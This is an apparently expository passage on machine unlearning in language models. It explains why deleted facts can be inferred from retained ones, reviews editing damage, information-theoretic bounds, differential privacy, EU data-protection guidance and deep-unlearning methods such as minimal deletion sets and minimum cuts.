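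The path-star graph contains some facts that can be inferred from others and some that can't. The links imply which leaf belongs to which branch, so a model can recover that fact after a developer deletes it. But one link does not imply another. If a developer cuts each of 1,000 paths in the middle, removes every example that shows those paths whole and retrains the model, nothing in the remaining data indicates which outer piece belongs to which inner piece.

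| | Unrelated facts | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| Associative storage | Retraining removes the deleted fact | The model has no direct score for the deleted fact, but someone can deduce it from the others |
| Geometric storage | Retraining removes the deleted fact | The model's vectors can still give the deleted fact a high score |

Geometric storage matters most when facts are related, because a single question may then be enough to recover a deleted one. Related facts can also undo a deletion later, since Fazel and colleagues found that deleted facts return to knowledge-graph embeddings when ordinary training continues.

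A model can also combine facts by writing out the steps. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed questions that chain several relations, such as who the mother of someone's wife is. Their models need either a layer about N × R wide or embeddings whose length grows with Rᵏ to answer a k-step question directly. With 16 relations, Rᵏ is 256 for two steps and 4,096 for three. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, embeddings with a length of order R log N + k are enough. A model that reasons in writing could therefore reconstruct a fact that its vectors do not contain.

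### Editing one fact in a ring

When related facts share a geometry, removing one could also damage others that the developer wants to keep. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of damage in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, although they replaced facts rather than deleting them.

The researchers arranged 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Every ring has eight relations, which name the entity one, two, three or four places away in either direction. A two-layer transformer learned these facts with 94% to 99% accuracy and could fill in some withheld from training. Its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

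The relations in a ring constrain one another. If 6 comes directly after 5, and 7 directly after 6, then 7 must be two places after 5. The researchers used ROME to replace one correct answer with a false one between one and four places away on the ring. They then tested the model's recall of its other facts.

| Distance of the false answer | Drop in recall, in percentage points | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
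| 1 place | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | 67 | 21 to 22 |
| 3 places | 75 to 77 | 25 to 27 |
| 4 places | 75 to 78 | 27 to 29 |

To calculate the distortion, they recorded the distances between all pairs of entity vectors in a table, D, before the edit and in another table, D′, after it. The measure is

‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero if no distance changes. It also rises if the whole ring grows without changing shape. For example, an edit that made every distance 2.8 times as long would score 1.8. A small value is therefore compatible with an intact ring, which may be why an edit of one place did so little harm. At larger distances, the researchers' plots show the ring breaking up, and they call this "representation shattering".

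An edit in one ring did about as much damage in the other two. The rings have independent orders, so logical connections between facts cannot explain this. One possible reason is that the model had only 24 numbers per vector for three rings of 2,048 entities, which left little room to represent the rings separately.

Even edits that corrected a model's mistake reduced its recall by about 22 points on average. The distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy across these edits. Three newer editing methods caused less distortion, but a false answer four places away still reduced recall by 46 to 70 points.

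Deletion may be less harmful than these edits because it only removes the right answer. The edits add a false answer, which contradicts the remaining facts and pulls the entity towards a particular wrong place on the ring.

### Evidence from larger models

All of these experiments used small models and artificial facts. Each entity had its own token, whereas a real name often takes several. On the large path-star graphs, the model failed unless its training data gave every link in both directions, which ordinary text rarely does. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider it unclear whether their findings extend to natural language. They note that language models have had mixed results at combining two facts without writing out the steps.

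Ravfogel and colleagues looked for linear structure in five existing language models, the largest of which have about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal vector for a subject to the output vector for the answer's first token. They then applied the map to other subjects and ranked every token in the vocabulary. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank averaged over the models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, and 0.44 for films, the lowest score.

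The map for people reached only 0.44 on the input embeddings. The best layers were mostly between half and four fifths of the way through the network. Much of the structure therefore appears only as the model processes the name. Some erasure methods edit only the token embeddings, so they may miss part of this structure.

The researchers repeated the test with three of the models on T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia, using only facts that each model had learned. The map ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time.

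These results show that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it to answer. Because real facts are correlated, the map may sometimes recover a likely guess rather than a stored fact.

Nishi and colleagues found that the internal vectors for the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct form a ring in calendar order. They applied 36 edits that taught the model wrong answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. As the false answers went from one month off to three, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The ring in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters also became more distorted.

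The evidence was weaker for facts that do not form a ring. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to place 25 European cities in different countries. The vectors showed no recognisable tree of countries and cities, and moving a city to the most distant country caused only about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest one.

Editing can also damage a large model for reasons mostly unrelated to how its facts are arranged. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A shift of 0.1 is minor in a direction where values typically differ by 1, but ten times the normal variation where they differ by 0.01. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a single edit often caused shifts larger than the normal variation in many directions.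 The editing methods that changed the model's parameters consistently harmed its abilities. A simple system that left the model unchanged and retrieved the new facts from an external store did better in every comparison.

The damage also depends on the editing method. Liu and colleagues' method, ManiEdit, penalises changes most heavily in the directions where the existing vectors vary most. It therefore allows larger changes in the directions with little variation, which Ren and colleagues consider fragile, although the two papers measure variation at different points in the network. After 500 consecutive ManiEdit edits, the model stayed within 1% to 2% of its original score on most of six tests of general ability, whereas it collapsed within 100 to 200 edits with the other methods Liu and colleagues tried. A model can keep its general abilities and still lose a few facts closely related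 to the edited one.

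## What it means to remove a fact, and what retraining leaves

Suppose Camila Flores asks a developer to remove the fact that Wyatt Ross is her child, and the developer tells her that the model no longer contains it. The developer could mean that the model doesn't output the fact, that the model matches one trained without the fact, or that nobody can infer the fact from the model. A model can meet any one of these definitions and fail another.

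### Three tests of removal

Suppression is the easiest to achieve. The developer asks "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?" in several wordings and checks that the model never answers "child". Gradient ascent on that answer may be enough, and so may an output filter, a separate program that blocks certain answers before users see them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter can work against removal, because the operator may have to keep the information to recognise and block it.

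Wei and colleagues give an example of suppression without removal. They measured a model's uncertainty about a triple by the entropy of its three possible answers (yes, no and unknown), which is 0 if the model is sure of one answer and about 1.58 if all three are equally likely. Unlearning raised the entropy of (Oxford Properties, owns, Brookfield Place) from 0.41 to 1.21, so the fact looked forgotten. But the entropy was only 0.73 for (Oxford Properties, owns, Brookfield Office Properties) and 0.36 for (Brookfield Office Properties, owns, Brookfield Place), so anyone who asked the model about those two facts could work out the third.

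A stricter test compares the edited model with the retrained model, which in Camila's case would be trained on the other 699 facts in the data set. Yoon and colleagues defend this definition and accept that if a useful ability depended on the forget set and the retrained model lacks it, the edited model must lose it too. If the retrained model names Wyatt as Camila's child because of what it learned from the other facts, an edited model that doesn't give that answer doesn't match it.

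Deep unlearning requires that nobody can infer the fact from what the model retains. The developer would have to remove at least one of the two supporting facts, such as who Wyatt's father is, and then look for other retained facts that imply the target fact. The resulting model no longer matches the retrained model, which can name Wyatt's father.

| What the developer does | Does the model state the fact? | Does it match the retrained model? | Can someone infer the fact? |
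|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the answer with a filter | No | No | Yes |
| Retrains without the fact | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains without the fact and without Wyatt's father | Probably not | No | Not by the same route |

The outcome marked "possibly" in the middle row is a real risk. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examines the retrained model for TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. The model had never trained on the forget-set questions, but a considerable share of its answers to them contained the right information, even for some facts that seemed hard to infer. The paper suggests that the forget-set authors resembled the retained ones closely enough for the model to guess.

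Bogen and colleagues found a similar case among image generators. The training data for CommonCanvas contains only images with Creative Commons licences, so it has no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. But it includes people's photographs of Mickey Mouse, from places such as Disney World, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

### Why perfect unlearning can leave a fact behind

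Better unlearning methods would not close the gap between retraining and deep unlearning. The reason is a short argument with three premises:

1. Exact unlearning produces the retrained model.
2. The retrained model has learned the retained facts, including that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.
3. Those two facts imply that Wyatt is Camila's child.

Someone can therefore infer the deleted fact from an exactly unlearned model.

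The premise about exact unlearning is true by definition. Whether the model has learned the retained facts has to be tested, because a model that is too small or was trained too briefly may not have learned them. The retained facts imply the deleted one in some cases, such as the invented family, but not in others, such as Ravfogel and colleagues' random birthplaces. Exact unlearning can therefore remove a fact completely, but it isn't guaranteed to.

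Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about dangerous knowledge in *UnUnlearning*. In their example, a model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly but has to keep "big", "striped" and "cat" because the model needs them for other purposes. A user can then describe a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

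They call this "ununlearning" and observe that no method could remove the concept better than never training on it. Their paper deals only with keeping a model from being useful for forbidden purposes, not with privacy. The two cases also differ in that the user has to supply the definition of a tiger, whereas Camila's family ties follow from facts in the model and a rule that almost everyone knows.

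### A test based on information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a criterion that doesn't depend on how the model is questioned. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the training data would have reflected this, and training would have produced different weights. If unlearning has removed the founding year, the weights left afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases, though they may still differ by chance.

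To write this as a formula, let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and a yes/no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty.

Deeb and Roger apply the formula only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because people can often narrow down an answer from general knowledge. For example, anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. For their experiments, Deeb and Roger looked for facts that nobody could realistically work out from the other facts and the rest of the training data. If an attacker recovers such a fact after unlearning, the model must have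 kept a hidden trace of it. This restriction makes the experiments easier to interpret, but it excludes facts like Camila's tie to Wyatt, which a model can work out from the facts it retains.

### How much information has to remain

Applying the formula without the restriction shows what happens to these facts. Let R stand for the retained facts, and suppose that someone can read them off the unlearned model by asking questions. The information in the weights then has two parts:

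I(U(θ); Y) = I(R; Y) + I(U(θ); Y | R).

I(R; Y) is what the retained facts reveal about the answer. I(U(θ); Y | R) is what the weights reveal to someone who already knows all the retained facts, which makes it a measure of the hidden trace. Mutual information is never negative, so

I(U(θ); Y) ≥ I(R; Y).

The retrained model has zero hidden trace because its weights depend only on R and on random choices independent of Y. Retraining therefore removes as much information as any method can while leaving R readable. If the retained facts determine the answer, as they do for Camila and Wyatt, all of the information about it remains.

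Most real inferences are less certain. Suppose Y is a yes/no fact with even odds and R lets someone guess it correctly 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is at most

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so at least 0.53 of the original 1 bit stays in the model. The true figure can be higher. If R settles the answer in 80% of cases and is no help in the other 20%, coin tosses in those cases still bring the accuracy to 90%, but R now reveals 0.8 bits. For an accuracy of 60% the minimum is only 0.03 bits, and for 99% it is 0.92.

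The same calculation works for facts with more than two possible answers. If Wyatt's year of birth could be any of 100 equally likely years, its uncertainty is 6.6 bits. If retained facts about his relatives narrow it to 20 equally likely years, 4.3 bits remain, so the model still reveals 2.3 bits.

The remaining data can reveal many bits about a fact without making it easy to guess. If a developer deletes 100 of the 4,096 random birthplaces, elimination lowers the uncertainty about each one from 12 bits to 6.6. The remaining data therefore reveals 5.4 bits, but an attacker still has only a 1% chance of guessing any one birthplace. It would be unreasonable to require a score of exactly zero in this case.

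The bound assumes that the model still has all the retained facts. If an edit damages some of them, the bound applies only to what someone can still read from the model. Once the hidden trace is gone, a developer can remove more information about the target only by making the retained facts less accurate or less accessible.

### Whether an inferred fact is in the model

Arguably, a model doesn't store a fact that users have to infer. The distinction between stored and inferred facts matters if the complaint is about consent. According to Bogen and colleagues, deleting a person's records from the training data may satisfy a request based on lack of consent, even if people can still infer things about that person from other data, as long as that data was used with proper consent. But they note that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when it forms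 part of a consumer's profile.

It is also hard to tell what a model "stores". In the TransE example, the vectors for Camila, Wyatt and "child" fit together exactly even if the triple connecting them was never in the training data. Someone examining those vectors could not tell whether the model was trained on the triple or only on the facts that imply it.

Another objection is that the model may fail to make the inference, as often happens. The formula does not account for this, because mutual information includes everything that an observer with unlimited time and skill could extract from the weights. A developer might reasonably care only about what people can extract in practice. For Camila's family, however, extraction takes only two questions and a rule about parents. It is harder when the evidence is thousands of clues that each reveal little, and an attacker would then benefit from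 a model that had already combined them.

### Finding a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can reconstruct a fact from related facts. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples that gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not identify a coded city from a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances so that the figures would not match ones the model had memorised.

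A single distance fits every place on a circle, so no single example identified the city. But when the researchers asked which city "City 50337" or another label stood for, the trained models gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a food eaten there from options that included foods of neighbouring countries, the models gave the right answer 57% probability. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models wrote out no reasoning.

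The labels contained random digits, so the models could not have learned earlier which cities they stood for. No fact had been deleted, and the models held no hidden trace of the answer. They could identify the cities only by combining the examples with what they already knew about geography. The experiment therefore shows what a model might recover after a developer removed every direct statement of a fact from the training data and retrained the model.

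The models seem to combine the examples during training. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the extra training and did not let it reason in writing. It essentially failed to identify the cities. They conclude that the trained models had probably worked out the city during training, because those models were unlikely to recall and combine the examples while answering.

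In another task, the models trained on individual coin flips and had to judge how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to 80%. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The evidence for a hidden fact can be spread over more than a hundred examples that look harmless.

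The abilities were unreliable. The models could define simple functions such as x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, although differences in how the two were built could explain part of this. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They also made the task easier by providing about 5,000 examples for each city, all in a similar format, whereas ordinary training data usually contains fewer clues about a deleted fact, mixed with a lot of irrelevant text. But current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to which inferences they would miss.

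Later studies found that models can also infer facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, and could sometimes report this pattern with a statement like "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give 19th-century bird names and began to act more generally as if it were living in that century.

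Such inferences can also be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models and found that one mechanism produces both correct inferences and invented facts. The models learned to associate two concepts from a few examples, whether or not the two were related. If the training data mentions several florists who happen to have sons, for example, a model might state that another florist has a son too. A correct answer after unlearning may therefore be a lucky guess rather than an inference from good evidence. A confident false statement about someone's family may also be as unwelcome to that person as a true one.

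### What the formal guarantees compare

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that the edited model stays within the tolerance set by ε and δ. Like exact unlearning, it limits how much the forget set can still influence the model, but not what someone can infer from the retain set.

Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee before anyone asks for a deletion. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one data set as with the other. With a small ε, adding or removing one record barely changes which models the procedure is likely to produce. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* describes the guarantee as a measure of the extra risk a person takes by participating in a database. A developer who trained a model with a small ε could leave it unchanged after a single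 deletion request, since it would already be close to what retraining would produce. Bogen and colleagues note that some researchers consider unlearning unnecessary in such cases.

The guarantee weakens when several records carry information about the same fact. If Wyatt had different parents, the record that he is Camila's child would change, along with the one about his father and perhaps dozens about siblings and grandparents. Comparing a world where the fact is true with one where it is false therefore means changing all these records at once, and for k records the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.11 for one record, 1.35 for three and about 22,000 for a hundred, which is too large to guarantee much about the fact.

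Differential privacy still protects Camila better than certified unlearning if only a few records expose her. With a small ε, the model can learn very little from any single record, including those that contain the two supporting facts. Certified unlearning doesn't limit the supporting facts this way, so the model may have learned them perfectly. The drawback of differential privacy is that it also prevents the model from learning other facts that appear only once, including useful ones.

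Even matching the retrained model can be impossible without the original training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies algorithms that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that different data sets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion.

A program could learn the minimum height for a fairground ride by storing the height of the shortest child the staff let on. It would store 120 centimetres for a data set of 120, 125 and 150, and also for one of 120, 145 and 150. If the shortest child's family asks for deletion, retraining gives 125 for the first data set and 145 for the second. An algorithm that is given only the stored minimum and the deleted height can't distinguish the two cases, so any answer it gives is at least 10 centimetres off in one of them.

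Radić and colleagues show that a learner of this kind may have to retain as much information as the entire data set in order to handle every possible request. A developer who keeps little data to protect people's privacy may therefore be unable to honour their later deletion requests accurately.

### What outsiders already know

Database designers faced a similar difficulty, called the inference problem, long before machine learning. Suppose a company's database hides individual salaries but lets users see totals for groups. If ten employees earn 500,000 dollars together and the nine other than Camila earn 455,000, a user can subtract one total from the other to learn that Camila earns 45,000.

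In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database cannot achieve this in general. In their example, a database gives the average height of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and learn Gross's exact height. This works even if the database contains no record about Gross that could be deleted.

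The proof generalizes this example. Suppose the secret is a single bit, such as whether a person has a certain illness. The database provides another bit that outsiders can't predict, such as whether an average height in millimetres is odd or even. Someone who knows both bits announces only whether they match. If the database's bit is equally likely to be either value, the announcement alone reveals nothing about the illness. But a person with access to the database can look up that bit and work out the secret.

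Dwork and Naor concede that such an outsider is "arguably contrived", but no useful model can keep a fact safe from every possible combination of outside knowledge. A definition of deep unlearning therefore has to state which knowledge it covers. Wu and colleagues' definition covers the facts that the model retains and a fixed list of family rules. A developer can test a model against those facts and rules, but someone who knows others may still reconstruct the removed fact.

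One objection is that people could infer the deleted fact from outside knowledge anyway. If newspapers have reported who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, an attacker who has read them learns nothing new from a retrained model. Removing the supporting facts from the model would protect Camila only from people who had not read the reports. But an attacker can also get those facts from the model, or learn from it a pattern that makes other facts revealing. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who enters a person's address and demographic details into a model trained on the health data of similar people. The model can then reveal something about that person's health, even though the developer removed all of that person's records before training. To prevent this, the developer would have to block the answer or remove the general pattern, which may be medically useful.

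### What European guidance asks for

European data-protection guidance contains parts of all three tests. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chances of someone extracting personal data about the people in the training data, or obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This requires more than checking a few direct questions, because it includes extraction that yields only probable answers.

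If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, the authorities can order the developer to delete part or all of the data set or to retrain the model, as the law firm CMS explains in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. Retraining without the unlawfully processed data would remove any hidden trace of it, but would leave whatever people can infer from the remaining data.

The board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for public consultation in July, come closer to deep unlearning. Their three tests for anonymity are whether someone can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person. Data that fails one test can still count as anonymous after further analysis. An inference matters most if it is precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish the person from others and treat them differently. Naming Camila's child would probably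 meet that description, while narrowing Wyatt's year of birth to 20 candidates might not. The guidelines state that they do not interpret laws requiring the erasure of the original data, so they give no guidance on how a developer should answer Camila's request.

On the same day, the board adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also for consultation. The guidelines list measures developers can take to reduce the risks of web scraping, including deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible and limiting how much a model memorises and repeats. These measures mostly address what a model takes directly from its training data.

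It is also unclear whose facts a request covers. The fact that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father doesn't mention Camila, but she could argue that it relates to her because it reveals who her child is. According to the board's anonymisation guidelines, information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content, and the connection may become apparent only after some processing. Wyatt and Xavier, however, might want the model to keep the fact.

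## Which supporting facts have to be removed as well

A developer who wants to stop people from using the model to infer Camila's tie to Wyatt has to delete other true facts along with the tie itself. The developer can usually choose among several sets of facts to delete, which differ in size and in whom the facts are about.

### What follows from the retained facts

Wu and colleagues start from a set K, the facts that the model knows, and a fixed list of rules. The deductive closure of K is K together with everything that someone can derive from it using the rules. To compute it, apply every rule to the known facts, add the conclusions, and repeat until no rule yields anything new. A method that removes a set of facts U deeply unlearns the target if

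target ∉ closure(K − U).

This definition covers only deductions that are certain under the listed rules. If the remaining facts make the target 90% likely, it counts as removed, although much of the information about it is still in the model.

Four facts are enough for an example:

- T, the target: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
- A: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- B: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
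- D: (Xavier Ross, child, Wyatt Ross)

Two rules connect them. T follows from A and B together. A follows from D, because if Xavier's child is Wyatt and Xavier is a man, then Wyatt's father is Xavier.

Deleting T and A is not enough, because A can be derived again from D, and T then follows from A and B. The only sets that work without including unnecessary facts are {T, B} and {T, A, D}. Wu and colleagues call each of these a minimal deep unlearning set. Deleting the whole set blocks every derivation of the target, but the deletion would fail if the developer kept any one of its facts. A minimal set need not be the smallest one, since {T, A, D} is minimal but has one more fact than {T, B}.

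### Scoring a deletion

Two scores measure how well a method did. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed. Since there may be several minimal sets, the score uses the one that gives the highest share:

recall = max over minimal sets M of |U ∩ M| / |M|.

If a method removes T and A, it has removed half of {T, B} and two thirds of {T, A, D}. Its recall is the larger share, 2/3. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the chosen minimal set that the model still knows. Of the 700 facts in the invented family's data set, 697 lie outside {T, A, D}. If a method removes all three facts in {T, A, D} and 70 others, its recall is 1 and its accuracy is 627/697, or 0.90.

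Anyone can still deduce T after a deletion with a recall of 2/3, or any recall below 1. To see why, suppose a deletion blocks T. The developer could then put the deleted facts back one at a time, skipping any that would make T deducible again. The facts still missing at the end form a minimal set, and the original deletion contained all of it, so its recall was 1.

### Finding a minimal set

Listing all the minimal sets quickly becomes impractical. If a target has ten separate derivations with two premises each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to delete one premise from each. Each deleted premise may have its own derivations, which the developer must also block. Wu and colleagues note that finding the exact set needed for the recall score can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

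Database researchers study a closely related problem called resilience, which is to find the smallest number of entries to delete so that a query no longer has an answer. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) covers queries that use each table at most once. It proves that the problem for each such query is either solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the database's size, or NP-complete. That result doesn't cover a rule about a brother's brother, which uses the same relation twice. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) proves the same division for queries over a single relation between pairs, including those that use it repeatedly. For queries that follow a chain of relations through a graph, as in tracing a family tree, *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024) shows that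 the problem is hard for some simple queries and easy for some more complicated ones. The difficulty of finding the smallest set of facts to remove can therefore depend as much on the form of the rules as on the number of facts.

Wu and colleagues use a random search instead of an exact solution. The program starts with the target and finds every way to derive it from other facts. For each derivation that the deletion doesn't yet block, it picks one premise at random and adds it to the deletion. It then repeats the process for each premise it has added. In the example, the program starts with T and has to pick A or B. It stops if it picks B, but if it picks A, it also adds D, because D implies A.

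The resulting set blocks the target but may be larger than necessary, so the program goes through its facts in random order and restores any that don't make the target deducible again. The facts still removed form a minimal set. Repeating the search with different random choices produces more minimal sets, and for over half the target facts it found between 6 and 17. Because the search can miss the minimal set that gives an unlearning method its highest recall, the estimated recall may be too low but never too high.

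All of this depends on having the right rules. Under one of the published example rules, if Clara is Ann's child and Ben's wife, then Ben is Ann's child. This treats a son-in-law as a son and may be a misprint. If the search used this rule, the recall score would require methods to remove facts that don't imply the target.

### Removing one fact from the invented family

Wu and colleagues call the invented family's data set EDU-RELAT. They chose five facts from each of the 11 family relations and tried to remove each of the 55 facts separately.

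They tested gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that rely on a copy of the model trained intensively on the target fact. The task-vector method calculates how the copy's parameters differ from the original's and shifts the original's parameters in the opposite direction. "Who's Harry Potter" lowers the probability of the tokens that this training made more likely in the copy, without changing the original's parameters. Each method has a setting that controls its strength. The table gives the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

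| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

The best result, 77%, means that Llama 2 lost roughly 160 facts outside the minimal set in trying to remove one target fact. A minimal set can contain more than ten facts, but that explains only a small part of the damage. "Who's Harry Potter" scored very low because its recall levelled off at a low value, however strong the setting. When the researchers required the models to keep at least 80% of the other facts, gradient ascent's average recall was 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3. Any recall below 1 leaves the target deducible, so even a run that reaches the 0.8 threshold may have failed by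 the definition of deep unlearning.

The methods had little chance of doing well, because each was given only the target fact. Gradient ascent's training objective required only the removal of that fact, which it could achieve without much loss of accuracy. It removed supporting facts only as a side effect of a stronger setting. The experiment therefore measures whether the collateral damage falls on the facts that imply the target, and most of it fell elsewhere.

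But the damage was uneven. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 80% on biographical facts, while it fell to about 60% on family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the family facts being closer to the target, which is itself a family fact. They also suggest that the Llama models did better than the two smaller ones because larger models better capture how facts are related.

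### Searching for the paths and cutting them

A developer who knew the supporting facts could add them to the forget set along with the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DUMIC, or "Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts", a method that tries to find these facts by questioning the model and needs no list of rules.

The search starts from the target's subject. The program prompts the model for facts about this entity, lists the other entities in the answer, and prompts the model to describe how each is related to the first. It repeats this for every new entity until it reaches the target's object or a step limit. The model's answers may leave out entities that it associates with the subject, so the program also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns the activity in the model's intermediate layers into likely words.

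A chain of facts connecting two people doesn't always support the target fact. For example, two people who went to the same school may not be siblings. The program therefore uses a language model to check whether the facts on each path together support the target. It then tests the original model on the remaining facts with multiple-choice questions that include "Unknown" as an option, and keeps a fact only if the model answers correctly and with enough confidence.

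The last step chooses what to delete. Each fact has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and the program looks for the cheapest set that breaks every path from subject to object. Suppose two paths lead from Camila to Wyatt. One goes through her husband Xavier, who is Wyatt's father. The other also goes through Xavier, but continues to his daughter Dana, whose brother is Wyatt. These are the costs:

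| Fact | Cost |
|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.9 |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.7 |
| Xavier's child is Dana | 0.6 |
| Dana's brother is Wyatt | 0.8 |

The program breaks both paths by deleting the facts with the lowest total confidence, even if that means deleting more facts. Deleting the marriage breaks both paths and removes a confidence of 0.9. The next-lowest total is 1.3, for deleting Wyatt's father and Xavier's tie to Dana, so the program deletes the marriage. If the model's confidence in those two facts were 0.4 and 0.3, the program would delete both of them and keep the marriage.

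This is called a minimum cut, and fast algorithms for finding one have existed for decades. The approach avoids the hard search for minimal sets by treating all support as paths in one combined graph. It can delete more than necessary, because pieces of two supporting paths may join into a third path that supports nothing, and the cut has to break that path too.

### Results on two larger models

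To test DUMIC, Wang and colleagues built a reference graph of 4,122 facts about 1,862 entities from the seven Harry Potter novels. For both Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, they targeted 100 facts that the model had learned and that had the most supporting paths in the graph. They then compared three forget sets. The first contained only the 100 targets. The second added every supporting fact that the search had found, for a total of 616 facts on Qwen and 639 on Gemma. The third, DUMIC's minimum cut, contained 236 facts on Qwen and 232 on Gemma.

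Their effectiveness score measures how much the model's confidence falls along the supporting paths in the reference graph. A path's confidence is the model's lowest confidence in any fact on it. The path's score is the fraction of that confidence that is lost, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25. If the model gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown", the path scores 1. The researchers average the path scores for each target and then average over the targets.

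They also asked about 30 facts near each target and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table gives results for gradient ascent on Gemma and, on both models, for NPO combined with training on a retain set. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 90.0% on the reasoning test and Gemma scored 81.4%.

| Model and method | Facts removed | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
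| Qwen, NPO with retain set | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| | All supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| | Minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
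| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Gemma's perfect effectiveness score with gradient ascent came from a model that no longer worked. Every wrong answer counts as a broken path, so a model that gets everything wrong gets the highest possible score. Yet the damaged model still scored 73.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 76.0% before unlearning. That test ranks given answers by the probability the model assigns them, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Much of its knowledge was evidently still there, and some of the apparent forgetting may have been an inability to answer questions.

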